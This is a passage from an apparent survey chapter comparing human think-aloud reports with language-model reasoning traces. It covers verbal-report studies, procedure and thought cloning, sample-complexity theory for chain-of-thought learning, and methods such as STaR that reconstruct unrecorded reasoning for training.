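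k + (1 − k) ÷ 2 = 0.718, so k ≈ 0.44

That is close to the 48.4% of trials on which they stated a correct rule. When Dulany and O'Connell repeated the experiment, people put the card where they said they would on all but 11 of 34,408 trials. They might not have followed the same rules in silence, though, since stating a rule may encourage someone to stick to it.

A remark is reasonable evidence that a thought occurred. Gaps in spoken reports are a more serious problem, because people tend to stop talking when a task becomes difficult, which is often when an observer most wants to know what they are thinking. Silence is therefore poor evidence that a thought didn't occur.

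### Explaining a choice afterwards

Three years earlier, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) had reached a much gloomier conclusion in *Telling More Than We Can Know*. In one experiment, they posed as consumer researchers and asked 52 passersby which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. Nobody gave its position as a reason, and when the researchers asked whether position had made a difference, virtually everyone said no.

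Nisbett and Wilson propose that people explain their choices by looking for a plausible cause instead of recalling how they decided. For example, people may say they preferred a stocking for its fine weave, since its place on a table doesn't sound like a reason to prefer it.

They also describe a 1931 experiment by Maier, who hung two cords from a ceiling and asked people to tie them together. The cords were too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other. One solution was to tie a weight to a cord and swing it. When people got stuck, Maier casually set a cord in motion, and they typically found the solution within 45 seconds. Fewer than a third mentioned this hint, even after persistent questioning. Maier had also shown some people a useless hint, a weight twirling on a cord, and all of them said the useless hint had helped and the real one had not.

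If people explain their judgments using general theories of behavior, an outsider with the same theories should explain them equally well. Nisbett and Bellows tested this by having women read a job application and judge the applicant. The researchers varied five facts, such as whether the applicant was attractive or had spilled coffee at the interview. The women then said how much each fact had influenced their judgments. Observers who had not seen the application guessed how such facts would influence their own judgments.

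The readers' reports and the observers' guesses correlated with each other at 0.77 to 0.99. Both groups were accurate about what affected judgments of intelligence (0.94 for readers and 0.98 for observers), probably because everyone knows that good grades suggest intelligence. For the other three judgments, the readers' reports had almost no relation to the true effects, with correlations from −0.31 to 0.14. Each correlation rests on only five facts, so the exact figures mean little. Still, the comparison with observers shows that even an accurate explanation may not come from looking inward.

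Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge that they deliberately chose situations where they expected people to be wrong. They also note that shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. The experiments show that people can be badly wrong about why they chose something, but not how often they are wrong in everyday life.

### How far the two positions conflict

The two articles disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Nisbett and Wilson accept that people know what they are attending to, what they plan to do and often the intermediate results of their thinking. Ericsson and Simon expect to find these same things in short-term memory. All four would trust a pupil who says "carry the 3" while multiplying, but would be wary if the pupil explained a week later why they like that method.

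Ericsson and Simon also point out that many of the questions in the earlier article could not be answered from memory. Someone in one experimental condition cannot remember why they behaved differently from people in another, because they never made that comparison. The stockings study has a similar problem, since the preference for the right-hand side appears only in a count of many shoppers' choices, which no single shopper saw.

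Researchers still disagree about how much thinking passes through short-term memory. If most of the thinking involved in choosing a stocking or solving Maier's puzzle happens elsewhere, even a perfect running commentary would miss it. Ericsson and Simon can explain any missing report by saying that the information never reached short-term memory, so their theory is hard to refute unless it predicts in advance which reports will be missing. In some cases it does. For example, they cite an experiment in which people learned pairs of words with the help of linking words from earlier lists. As the theory predicts, people who practiced for ten extra rounds reported using fewer linking words.

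### Turning speech into a search graph

Think-aloud studies became less popular partly because coding the transcripts is slow. Wurgaft, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up the think-aloud method*, automated the coding. They asked 640 people to think aloud while playing the Game of 24, in which a player makes 24 from four numbers using addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. Each person had three minutes for each of ten problems. After discarding mostly silent or irrelevant recordings, the researchers were left with 4,947 attempts by 541 people.

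Suppose the numbers are 3, 4, 5 and 7, and a player says, "Three plus four is seven, no. Seven minus five is two, times three is six, times four is 24." The software processes the recording as follows:

1. A speech-recognition program transcribes it.
2. A language model converts the transcript into code that draws a graph. Each point in the graph is a set of available numbers, and each arrow is an operation. Here one arrow leads from {3, 4, 5, 7} to {5, 7, 7}, where the player gave up. Another path runs through {2, 3, 4} and {4, 6} to {24}.
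3. If the player had asked "Can I make a 4 and a 6?", the graph would also have an arrow pointing backward from 24 to {4, 6}, marking a subgoal.
4. A checker looks for errors, such as a wrong sum or a number the player didn't have, and returns faulty code to the language model up to five times.

Two of the researchers coded 50 attempts by hand, which took them more than eight hours on average. The best language model coded all 4,947 in under two hours for $74. The model agreed with the human coders less than the coders agreed with each other, so the graphs are more reliable for finding patterns across many people than for diagnosing one person.

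Different people's searches clustered around the same two- and three-step sequences far more than those of a program making random legal moves. Addition was the most common operation, followed closely by multiplication and subtraction, with division far behind. People tried more operations when they failed than when they succeeded.

People differed more in whether they worked backward. Only 9% of attempts included a subgoal, and 58% of people never set one. The subgoals were mostly pairs of numbers that multiply to 24, such as 4 and 6. People solved 65% of problems when they set one subgoal and 53% when they set none, but this difference shrank or disappeared when other language models did the coding. Even if the difference is real, subgoals may not have caused it, since people may set them when they already see a promising route.

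People solved 20% of the problems that required division, compared with 59% of the others. Of the people who got the division problems wrong, 47% never mentioned division in their transcripts. Wurgaft and colleagues conclude that failing to consider division was a main cause of failure. That is plausible, but some of these people may have considered it silently and rejected it.

The researchers also gave 60 people the same kind of problems without asking them to think aloud. This group solved 53% of matching problems, compared with 49% for people thinking aloud, a difference that could be due to chance. Talking added about seven seconds to the average attempt. The same problems were hard for both groups, which suggests that talking did not greatly change how people worked. But this evidence is limited, because the same problems can be hard for people using different methods.

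### Using speech to choose between mechanisms

A search graph describes one attempt at a problem, but researchers often want a general model of how someone makes decisions. Different processes can lead to the same choices, and speech might help narrow them down. Xie, Jagadish and colleagues (2026), in *Think-Aloud Reshapes Automated Cognitive Model Discovery Beyond Behavior*, tested this with 72 people who talked through 19 risky choices. A typical risky choice is between a sure $40 and a 50% chance of $100.

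A language model wrote small programs to predict each person's choices from the amounts and probabilities on offer. The researchers gave the model the person's choices on some of the trials and, in one of two conditions, also what the person had said. They scored each program on ten choices withheld from the model, then gave the model the best program so far and asked for a better one. They ran this search ten times per person in each condition and kept the best result.

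The score was the Bayesian information criterion, or BIC:

BIC = k × ln(n) − 2 × ln(L)

Here k is the number of adjustable settings in the program, n is the number of choices, and L is the probability the program gives to the person's choices. A lower score is better, and the first term penalizes complicated programs. Adding the spoken reports lowered the score for 43 of the 72 people (59.7%), and the average improvement was statistically significant.

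Xie and colleagues then grouped the winning programs by the structure of their calculations. They found three main families:

- *Explicit comparator* programs calculate the value of each option and subtract one from the other.
- *Integrated utility* programs first transform the amounts and probabilities, combine them into a score for each option, and then compare the scores.
- *Rule-based operator* programs apply conditions, such as "if one option is certain, take it", before combining the information.

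For 50 of the 72 people (69.4%), the best program came from a different family when the language model had seen the spoken reports than when it had not. The most notable shift was from explicit comparators to integrated utility, which happened for 57% of the people who started with explicit comparators.

### Whether the new mechanism is the true one

The improvement in fit suggests that people's speech contains information about their choices that a handful of earlier choices does not. That information may be about preferences rather than mechanism. Someone who says "I hate losing money" has revealed a preference that a program from any family could use.

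The researchers also used the ten held-out choices to pick the best program from many candidates, although the language model never saw those choices. This makes the test of fit less strict, because some programs will fit ten choices well by luck, and picking the best one favors them. Both conditions had this advantage, so it doesn't account for the difference between them, but a fresh set of choices would give a better estimate of that difference.

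The 69.4% figure is harder to interpret because Xie and colleagues give no baseline. A language model can write different programs each time it runs. If two searches using only a person's choices would end in different families half the time, much of the shift would not come from the spoken reports. The researchers could measure how often this happens by repeating the search without the reports. They could also give the language model someone else's transcript to see whether any talk about gambling pushes it toward integrated utility.

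Programs from different families can also make the same predictions. The softmax rule depends only on the difference between the options' values, so a program that subtracts one value from the other can make exactly the same predictions as one that scores each option separately. Xie and colleagues say that the shifts reflect real changes in how the programs are organized, which can be true even when the programs make identical predictions.

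The researchers describe better fit and changes of family as closely linked, but the percentages don't establish this. Of the 50 people who changed family, between 21 and 43 could also have had a better fit. For the 29 people whose fit didn't improve, there is little reason to prefer the program inspired by their speech.

The experiment shows that spoken reports can change which mechanism a researcher infers, but not that the new mechanism is correct. A stronger test would use gambles for which the two families predict different choices, or evidence not used in the search, such as eye movements. Someone who scores each option separately might look at an amount and its probability together, while someone who compares amounts first might look back and forth between the options.

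### Comparing human speech with model traces

Language models also produce step-by-step text that can closely resemble a person thinking aloud. Li, Kargupta and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs*, compared the two on 30 problems. Ten were word problems with clear answers, ten asked for a diagnosis and a remedy, and ten were open-ended cases. They collected 1,346 transcripts of people thinking aloud and 450 model traces, one per problem from each of 15 text models.

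The researchers had another language model, GPT-4.1, score 28 elements of reasoning in each text, such as checking a step or working backward, as absent (0), partly present (1) or present (2). They then adjusted the scores for length. Model traces scored higher on 25 of the 28 elements. People more often commented on their circumstances and on the limits of their own knowledge.

One problem concerns a friend who is warm in person but takes a day or two to answer texts. A human participant and a model both diagnosed a mismatch in communication styles. The participant used 285 words and talked about feeling hurt and wanting reassurance, while the model used 744 and began by breaking down "the situation the user described".

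People and models differed most clearly in their failed attempts. People's logical coherence score was 1.81 when they were right and 1.02 when they were wrong. For models the gap was only 0.18, so a wrong answer usually still came with a coherent trace. When people were wrong, they also talked more about their own limits, with remarks like "I am not good at this type of problems." An observer could therefore use the tone of a person's commentary as a rough warning sign, but a model's trace would give much less warning.

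Borchers, Vie and Azevedo (2026), in *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud*, tested whether a language model could imitate a beginner. They used 630 remarks by ten students working through chemistry problems with tutoring software, and asked GPT-4.1 to play a novice student and produce the next remark. They gave it either the student's previous remark alone or that remark together with the problem and the student's recent work.

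GPT-4.1's remarks were much longer than the students' and followed more closely from what came before. When one student said only "Two atoms", GPT-4.1 continued with "Alright, let me try to lay this out step by step" and solved most of the problem. With more context, its remarks became slightly more similar to the students' but also longer and more coherent. Borchers and colleagues suspect that models learn this style from polished solutions written by experts. A smaller model, WizardLM-2, showed the same pattern.

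The researchers also call the models overconfident, meaning that they overestimated how often students would succeed. Students got about 36% of their next steps right. GPT-4.1's average estimate was 69% when it was given only the previous remark, and 83% when it was given the wider context. But the format of the question made a large difference. When the model had to answer just "correct" or "incorrect" from the previous remark alone, it predicted success 42% of the time, much closer to the actual rate.

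These results apply to particular models and prompts. Borchers and colleagues used short prompts that did not describe how novices think, and they did not train the models on student speech. The larger comparison used 15 open models with at most 70 billion parameters each, all much weaker than the strongest systems available in late 2026.

Both studies compare the form of reports. The human transcripts leave out practiced steps, as Li and colleagues note, and people may check their work more often than they say. A model's trace may not describe the computation that produced its answer. The people were also speaking, whereas the models were writing. If the students had written their solutions for a teacher, their work would probably have looked more coherent and less hesitant, even if they had solved the problems the same way.

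Developers could also train a model on think-aloud transcripts until it hesitated, lost its train of thought and said "Two atoms" at the right moments. It would then score better on these measures of style, even if it worked out the chemistry exactly as before.

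## Learning from demonstrations that include the steps

A cloned policy learns from pairs of situations and actions. If the demonstrator's intermediate steps were also recorded, the learner can train on those too and then produce its own steps before it acts. Two early tests of this idea, in 2022 and 2023, used computer programs as demonstrators. A program can save its intermediate states exactly, while people who think aloud leave gaps.

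### Copying a search

In *Chain of Thought Imitation with Procedure Cloning*, Yang, Abbeel and colleagues (2022) trained policies to imitate a maze-solving program. The program uses *breadth-first search*, which explores every cell one move away, then every cell two moves away, and so on until it finds the goal.

An example maze has three rows of three cells, numbered 1 to 9 from left to right and top to bottom. The player is in cell 8, the goal is cell 1, and cells 3, 4 and 6 are walls.

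1. The search reaches 5 by moving up, 7 by moving left and 9 by moving right.
2. From 5 it reaches 2 by moving up. Cells 7 and 9 are dead ends.
3. From 2 it reaches the goal by moving left.
4. The program traces the route back from 1 through 2 and 5 to 8. The first move on this route is up, so the player moves up.

Ordinary cloning would use only the maze and the action "up". In *procedure cloning*, the policy also receives a snapshot of the grid after each stage, showing which cells the search has reached and by which move. Training minimizes

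− log P(snapshot 1 | maze) − log P(snapshot 2 | snapshot 1) − … − log P(action | last snapshot)

summed over all the demonstrations. This is the behavioral cloning formula with a term for every stage of the search. In a new maze, the search program doesn't run. The network produces a snapshot, takes it as its next input, and repeats this until the traced route reaches the player. The last snapshot determines the action, so the policy really does use the steps it produces.

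The researchers trained policies on up to 40 mazes and tested them on ten new ones. On 32 × 32 grids, ordinary cloning never reached the goal, while procedure cloning succeeded up to 100% of the time. The ordinary policy solved nearly all of its training mazes, so its network was large enough for the task, but nothing it learned carried over to the new mazes. Procedure cloning probably did better because a search spreads from one cell to the next in the same way in every maze, and each demonstration contains many examples of this. The connection between a whole maze and the best first move is much harder to learn from 40 mazes.

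A third policy learned to predict the snapshots as a side task, without using them to choose its action. This helped on 16 × 16 grids but not on the larger ones. The steps were therefore most useful when the policy had to use them to choose its action.

In other tasks, the researchers recorded less of the demonstrator's procedure. Two simulated robot arms had to sweep particles into bowls, and the policy first predicted the point the demonstrator was aiming for. It got 83.9% of the particles into the bowls, compared with 78.2% for the best earlier method. In a set of small arcade games, the demonstrator ran 500 simulations before each move, so its full search was awkward to record. The researchers kept only the best plan it found, written backward from a future position. The resulting policy learned to predict what the search would find rather than how to search, but it did well even in games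 with random disruptions, where the original search struggled.

Yang and colleagues note that someone has to decide which intermediate states to record and how to represent them. That choice sets the level of detail at which the learner can match the demonstrator. For example, a policy trained on maze snapshots may fill in the cells of each snapshot in a different order from the program.

### Copying thoughts in words

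In *Thought Cloning*, Hu and Clune (2023) used demonstrations with steps written in English. Their agent moves through a simulated grid of nine rooms containing doors, keys, balls and boxes. It receives a mission, such as putting a key next to the blue ball, and can see only a small area in front of it.

The agent has two parts. The *Thought Generator* takes the mission, what the agent has seen and its earlier thoughts, and writes a short phrase such as "open red door to explore". The *Action Generator* takes the mission, what the agent has seen and the current thought, and chooses a move. Training minimizes

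− α log P(thought | mission, observations, earlier thoughts) − log P(action | mission, observations, current thought)

summed over every moment of every demonstration. The researchers set α (alpha) to 2, which gives the thoughts twice the weight of the actions.

Hu and Clune's data contained no human thoughts, although they present the method as a way to imitate human thinking. A hand-coded program solved the missions, and fixed rules translated its internal states into English. The researchers generated a million demonstrations this way and added occasional random thoughts and actions to make the data more like real commentary.

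| Training | Missions completed |
|---|---|
| Actions only | 91.2% |
| Actions only, with twice the data and a network about as large as Thought Cloning's | 92.7% |
| Thought Cloning's network, without training on thoughts | 65.5% |
| Thought Cloning | 96.2% |

Comparing against the network that scored 65.5% exaggerates the benefit of training on thoughts. That network passed unlabeled numbers between its two parts instead of words, its results varied widely from run to run, and it did worse than a much smaller network trained on actions alone. The comparison with 92.7% is fairer, and by that comparison training on thoughts still cut the failure rate roughly in half.

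The advantage grew when missions were longer or more complicated than those in training. When the researchers supplied the solver's own thoughts, the agent succeeded almost every time, even on the hardest missions. Most of its failures therefore came from generating the wrong thought rather than from carrying out a thought badly. The result also shows that the thoughts affected the actions, even though the Action Generator could see the room and might have learned to ignore the thoughts.

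An early version of the agent trained only with the solver's perfect thoughts. At step 53 of one test, it wrongly decided to pick up a blue box and stuck to that plan until time ran out at step 2,880. This is covariate shift again, as with the robot that grips a cup off center, but here the unfamiliar situation is one of the agent's own thoughts. The researchers fixed it by gradually replacing the solver's thoughts with the agent's during training, which gave the agent practice in recovering.

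Hu and Clune hoped that others would train agents on online videos of people narrating what they do. Such narration would have the usual gaps of spoken reports and would include talk unrelated to the task. *Chain-of-Thought Predictive Control* needs no narration because it looks for steps in the actions themselves. It picks out the moments when a subgoal is completed and trains a policy to predict the whole series of them as a guide to action.

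This approach is most widely used in language models, where the steps are ordinary text. *CoT Information* (Altabaa, Montasser and Lafferty, 2025) describes training on written steps as an important part of post-training. When no record of the steps exists, developers often reconstruct one.

### How many examples the learner needs

Experiments like these show that steps helped particular networks on particular tasks. Learning theorists ask how much steps can help in general. In *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought*, Joshi, Vardi and colleagues (2025) imagine a demonstrator with a single *step rule*, which reads a string of symbols and gives the next one. The demonstrator starts with a prompt and applies the rule T times, adding each new symbol to the string. The last symbol is the answer.

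The learner knows a class of possible rules that includes the demonstrator's, and sees examples in one of two forms:

- *Answers only:* the prompt and the last symbol.
- *Answers with steps:* the prompt and all T symbols.

In both cases, the learner has to predict the last symbol for new prompts. The theory concerns how many examples are enough to guarantee, with probability at least 1 − δ (delta), that the learner is wrong on at most a fraction ε (epsilon) of those prompts.

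Suppose the symbols are 0 and 1, T = 2, and the class contains three rules. "Differ" writes 1 if the last two symbols differ, "Match" writes 1 if they are the same, and "Both" writes 1 only if both are 1. The table shows the two symbols each rule writes, with the answer second.

| Prompt | Differ | Match | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 01 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 10 | 1, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
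| 11 | 0, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The rules Differ and Match always give the same answer, so a learner can't tell them apart from answers alone, however many it sees. One example that includes the steps is enough to distinguish them, because they never write the same first symbol. The distinction matters if the learner later has to run its rule for four steps, because the two rules would then give different results on every prompt.

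Realistic classes contain far more rules. Theorists measure a class's flexibility by its *VC dimension*, the size of the largest set of inputs on which the class's rules can produce every possible pattern of yes-or-no answers. If the VC dimension is d, learning from answers takes a number of examples proportional to (d + log(1/δ)) ÷ ε.

In the answers-only case, d is the dimension of the final answers, which can grow with T even if the step rules are simple. Joshi and colleagues proved upper limits on how fast the number of examples needed grows. *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran, 2026) settled most of the remaining questions. Both sets of results in the table assume that the class of step rules has a finite VC dimension.

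| What the learner sees | Joshi and colleagues | Hanneke and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | Grows at most in proportion to T, and does so for some classes | Can grow at almost any rate from constant to proportional to T, depending on the class |
| Answers with steps | Grows at most in proportion to log T | Does not depend on T |

More exactly, Hanneke and colleagues proved that with steps the learner needs at most

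(c ÷ ε) × (log(1/ε) + log(1/δ))

examples, where c depends on the class of rules but not on T. For answers only, take any growth rate r(T) that never decreases and for which r(T₁ + T₂) is at most r(T₁) + r(T₂). Some class of rules has final answers whose VC dimension is between r(T) and 2r(T).

One of their examples shows how answers can be of so little use. Each rule in the class has a secret sequence of 0s and 1s. If the string so far matches the start of the secret, the rule outputs the next symbol of the secret. Otherwise, it outputs 0. Suppose T = 3 and the secret begins 000101.

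| Prompt | Steps | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 0, 1 | 1 |
| 00 | 0, 1, 0 | 0 |
| 000 | 1, 0, 1 | 1 |

The three answers reveal the fourth, fifth and sixth symbols of the secret, one at a time. The steps for the last prompt reveal all three at once. With longer chains, each of T prompts can have an answer that depends on a different symbol of the secret. The VC dimension of the answers is therefore T, even though the VC dimension of the step rules is only 1.

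When the learner sees the steps, long chains need no more examples than short ones. A chain of T steps can fail up to T times as often as a single step, so the learner's step rule must be about T times as accurate. But each example also contains T uses of the rule, and the two effects roughly cancel. The actual proof is harder because the steps within one example aren't independent. It shows that the learner can rebuild its predictions from a small selection of the examples, so those predictions are unlikely to fit the remaining examples by luck.

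The theorem covers only the number of examples, so a chain ten times as long still takes more work to write down. The constant c can also be very large for some classes. *Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging* (2026) continues this work by studying whether learning to produce a long chain is any harder than learning to predict a single symbol.

### How informative the steps are

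Steps differ in how much they reveal about a rule. Altabaa and colleagues measure this with a quantity they call *CoT information*, where CoT stands for "chain of thought". For the demonstrator's rule f and a rival g, it is

I(f, g) = −log P(f and g give the same steps and the same answer)

where the probability is over random prompts. If the two rules usually look alike, the probability is close to 1 and the information is close to 0. For a whole class of rules,

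I(ε) = the smallest I(f, g) among rivals whose answers are wrong on more than a fraction ε of prompts

This value describes the harmful rival that is hardest to detect. A harmful rival matches one random example with probability at most e^(−I(ε)), and matches m examples with probability at most e^(−m × I(ε)). If the class contains N rules, the chance that any harmful rival matches them all is at most N times this. The chance is no more than δ when

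m ≥ (log N + log(1/δ)) ÷ I(ε)

The standard formula for learning from answers alone has ε in place of the CoT information, I(ε). Since I(ε) is never smaller than ε, including the steps can't increase the number of examples needed under these assumptions.

Return to the three rules, and suppose that the demonstrator uses Differ and that all four prompts are equally likely. The answers from Both are wrong only for the prompt 10, so Both matches a random answer with probability 3/4. Its steps and answer are both right only for the prompt 00, so it matches a random example with steps with probability 1/4. The information per example is −log(1/4) ≈ 1.39 with steps and −log(3/4) ≈ 0.29 without them. To rule out Both with 95% confidence, the formula gives:

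With steps: (log 3 + log 20) ÷ 1.39 ≈ 2.95, so 3 examples

Answers only: (log 3 + log 20) ÷ 0.29 ≈ 14.2, so 15 examples

The calculation leaves out Match because its answers are always right when T = 2. CoT information measures how much the steps help a learner predict answers. A learner can predict the answers correctly while following a different process from the demonstrator's.

The learner gains nothing from steps that are unrelated to the answer, but needs only one example if its steps state the whole rule. Altabaa and colleagues also simulated two cases between these extremes. In the first, small machines moved between states as they read a string, and the steps were the sequence of states. For strings of ten symbols, the theory predicted that learning the machine perfectly would take about 600 times fewer examples with steps, and the reduction in simulations was between 100 and 1,000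 times. Most of the information came from the earlier states. In the second case, each new symbol depended on a weighted sum of the previous eight. The predicted reduction was about sixfold, and the actual one was about fivefold.

### When the steps are random

In the theory so far, a demonstrator who sees the same prompt twice takes the same steps both times. People often don't, and language models usually sample each token from a probability distribution. In *Stochastic Autoregressive Learning*, Doron-Arad, Mehalel and Mossel (2026) study rules that give a probability of writing 1 at each step. The learner has to estimate the probability that the last symbol is 1.

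Suppose two rules each write a step and then an answer, each of which is 0 or 1. Both choose the step by a fair coin toss. The "copying" rule then repeats the step as its answer 90% of the time, while the "tossing" rule flips the coin again. Answers alone can't separate the rules, because the answer is 1 half the time under either one (for copying, 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5). Seeing the steps as well can separate them, but only gradually. The copying rule writes 1, 1 with probability 0.45 and the tossing rule with probability 0.25, so one such demonstration favors copying by only 1.8 to 1.

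Doron-Arad and colleagues show that if all three tasks demand the same accuracy, no general comparison between them holds. For some classes of rules, learning from full chains takes arbitrarily many times more examples than learning a single step, and learning from answers takes arbitrarily many times more again. General limits reappear when the required accuracies differ. For chains of M steps:

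- Learning from full chains with error ε takes no more examples than learning a single step with error ε ÷ M.
- Learning from answers with error ε takes at most about M ÷ ε times as many examples as learning from full chains with an error that is a fixed fraction of ε.

The error here measures how far the estimated probabilities are from the true ones. The researchers also studied in detail one class in which each probability depends on a weighted sum of the last d symbols. For chains of d² steps, the learner needs roughly d ÷ ε full chains or d² ÷ ε answers. If d is 100, it needs about a hundred times as many answers as full chains, ignoring constants and logarithms.

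The learner must also be able to process its examples in a reasonable time. Doron-Arad and colleagues show that, for the same class, a fast algorithm can learn from full chains, but no fast algorithm can learn from answers alone if *learning parity with noise* is as hard as cryptographers believe. In that problem, the learner must predict whether a hidden set of positions in a string of bits contains an odd number of 1s, and some of its training labels are wrong.

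### What the theorems assume about the demonstrator

The guarantees for fixed steps require the learner's class to contain the demonstrator's rule. Altabaa and colleagues show that when it doesn't, steps can make learning worse. Suppose a demonstrator writes out column additions, but the learner can choose only among different ways of rounding. Some of these give correct sums, but none produces the written columns. If the learner counts an example as wrong whenever the steps or the answer fail to match, every method is wrong on every example, so the learner can't tell accurate methods from inaccurate ones. It would do better to train on the answers alone.

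Skipped steps cause a related problem. In the theory, each new symbol follows from the prompt and the symbols already written. Someone practiced at addition may write only the final digits and carry mentally, so a rule that reproduces the written digits has to combine several operations. A class of simple step rules may not include such a rule, and a larger class would usually require more examples. Researchers have corrupted traces to test how much language models depend on correct steps in practice.

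The theory also treats the recorded steps as the ones that produced the answer. A pupil who rounds mentally but writes out column addition for the teacher can satisfy every condition in the theorems, because column addition would have produced the same lines and the same sum. The proof by Hanneke and colleagues covers the written steps as well as the answer, so with enough examples the learner will reliably write what the pupil writes. The learner still can't tell whether the pupil really added in columns, because the data would be the same either way.

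## Reconstructing reasoning that was never recorded

Most text leaves out the reasoning that produced it. A published proof omits the failed attempts, and a court opinion omits whatever the judge considered and dropped. Researchers have used language models to write the missing reasoning and then trained on it, which often produces better models. The usual tests don't measure whether the reconstructed reasoning resembles anything the author thought.

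### Explaining an answer after seeing it

Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, started with questions that had known answers but no explanations. Their method, the Self-Taught Reasoner, works as follows:

1. Show a language model a few worked examples, then ask it to write a *rationale* (a short explanation ending in an answer) for each training question.
2. Keep the rationales that end in the correct answer.
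3. For each question the model got wrong, reveal the correct answer as a hint and ask for another rationale.
4. Remove the hint and store the new rationale "as if the model had come up with the rationale without the hint".
5. Fine-tune the original model on everything collected, then repeat with the improved model.

The researchers call the third step *rationalization*. In everyday English, the word means finding a respectable reason for a choice already made, which is roughly what Nisbett and Wilson thought the shoppers in their stocking study were doing.

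Zelikman and colleagues tested the method on GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. On CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday life, fine-tuning on answers alone gave 60.0% accuracy. Training on rationales raised this to 68.8% without hints and 72.5% with them. A model 30 times larger, fine-tuned on answers, scored 73.0%. Hints made little difference on the grade-school math problems in GSM8K, where accuracy was 10.1% without them and 10.7% with them. Training on answers alone gave 5.8%.

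Checking only the answer lets bad reasoning through, especially on questions with five options, where a random guess is right a fifth of the time. One question describes a squirrel running up to its home and asks where a small dog is likely to be barking. The model wrote that squirrels are not small dogs, so the answer is a tree. This rationale passes the filter because a tree is the correct answer.

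Hints cause a different problem. In some runs, the researchers included hints in the training examples so that the model would not forget how to use them. When asked where a man might be waiting for his wife to arrive from France, the model explained that people wait for flights at airports, then concluded that he was at a train station. The answer key listed "train station", and the model had apparently learned to end with the hinted answer regardless of what its argument supported.

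*Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) describes two successors to STaR. V-STaR also keeps the incorrect solutions and uses them to train a second model that judges solutions. Quiet-STaR trains a model to generate a short thought alongside each token it predicts. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) proposes a similar loop for learning reasoning strategies.

### Treating text as the result of a hidden thought

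Ruan, Band and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts*, extended the idea from answers to any text. They treat a text X as the result of an unseen thought Z, which they call a *latent* thought:

p(X) = Σ p(Z) × p(X | Z)

The sum runs over every possible thought. Each term is the probability of having that thought times the probability that someone who had it would write X.

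One of their examples asks for the greater of two consecutive perfect squares that differ by 35. The answer is 324, because 18² − 17² = 324 − 289 = 35. Suppose a book prints only the answer. The author could have solved 2n + 1 = 35 to get n = 17 and squared 18, or could have gone through consecutive squares until two differed by 35. The table gives invented probabilities for these two methods and for a guess.

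| Thought | p(Z) | p(X given Z) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.270 |
| Going through the squares | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.090 |
| Guessing | 0.60 | 0.01 | 0.006 |

The products add up to p(X) = 0.366. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the author used algebra is 0.270 ÷ 0.366 ≈ 0.74.

Real text has far too many possible thoughts to list. Ruan and colleagues therefore use *expectation-maximization*, a procedure that alternates between guessing the hidden part of the data and retraining the model on those guesses:

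1. **Warm start.** A stronger model writes thoughts for a small amount of text, and the learner trains on them. Half the time the thought comes before the text, which trains the learner to think and then write. Otherwise it comes afterwards, which trains the learner to guess the thought from the text. The probability of such a guess is q(Z | X).
2. **Expectation step.** For each new passage, the learner proposes several thoughts and gives each one the weight p(Z) × p(X | Z) ÷ q(Z | X). It then picks one at random, favoring those with higher weights.
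3. **Maximization step.** The learner trains on the passages together with the chosen thoughts.
4. **Repeat.** The improved learner proposes new thoughts.

The weight is higher for thoughts that are simple and that make the text likely. Dividing by q lowers the weight of thoughts that are easy to propose only after seeing the text. For example, "the answer will be 324" makes the printed answer almost certain, but someone who has not yet solved the problem is unlikely to think it. A learner that has already seen 324 might propose it often, so this thought has a low p(Z), a high q and a low weight.

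### How much the thoughts help

In their main experiment, Ruan and colleagues trained a model with 1.1 billion parameters on mathematical web pages. They limited the original text to 480 million tokens and used GPT-4o-mini, a much stronger model, to write a thought for each short passage. Every method trained on a total of 8 billion tokens, so most repeated their data. The table shows accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, and on GSM8K.

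| Training text | MATH | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Original text, repeated | 5.74% | 5.76% |
| 8 billion tokens of different original text | 11.18% | 13.27% |
| Paraphrases | 11.06% | 12.43% |
| Paraphrases with reasoning added | 19.36% | 21.08% |
| Original text with latent thoughts | 25.38% | 33.59% |

Adding thoughts worked better than supplying almost 17 times as much original text. But much of the benefit came from training on worked mathematics, whether or not it explained the passage next to it. When the researchers trained another model on the same thoughts without pairing them with the passages they were meant to explain, it still scored 22.38% on MATH and 20.17% on GSM8K. Its gain over repeating the original text was about 85% of the full method's gain on MATH and half on GSM8K.

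The model may also have learned mathematics from GPT-4o-mini that the original pages did not contain. To reduce this influence, the researchers used GPT-4o-mini only for the warm start, then had the small model write its own thoughts for another 1.92 billion tokens. Its MATH score rose for three rounds, or four when they fine-tuned it on MATH problems before testing. Choosing among more proposed thoughts also helped. On GSM8K, the model's accuracy fell over the rounds when it had only a few examples in its prompt, though it still beat models trained on the original text. The researchers suspect that training on so much mathematical text made the model worse at understanding ordinary language. The decline disappeared when they fine-tuned the model before testing.

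Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026) tried the approach on general web text in *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*. They split each document into pieces and inserted rationales that derive each continuation from the text before it. The resulting model predicted unseen web text as well as they would expect from a model trained on 1.80 times as much original text. Simple rephrasing gave a factor of 1.48, and joining the rephrasings of a document into one long text gave 1.64. Kim and colleagues also used a stronger model to write the rationales and rephrasings, and they worry more about its influence on the rationales.

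Other researchers reward useful thoughts directly. In *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (2025), a model writes a chain of thought before predicting the next token of a text, and earns a reward if the prediction is right. *RLP* (2025) uses a finer measure:

reward = log p(next token | earlier text, thought) − log p(next token | earlier text)

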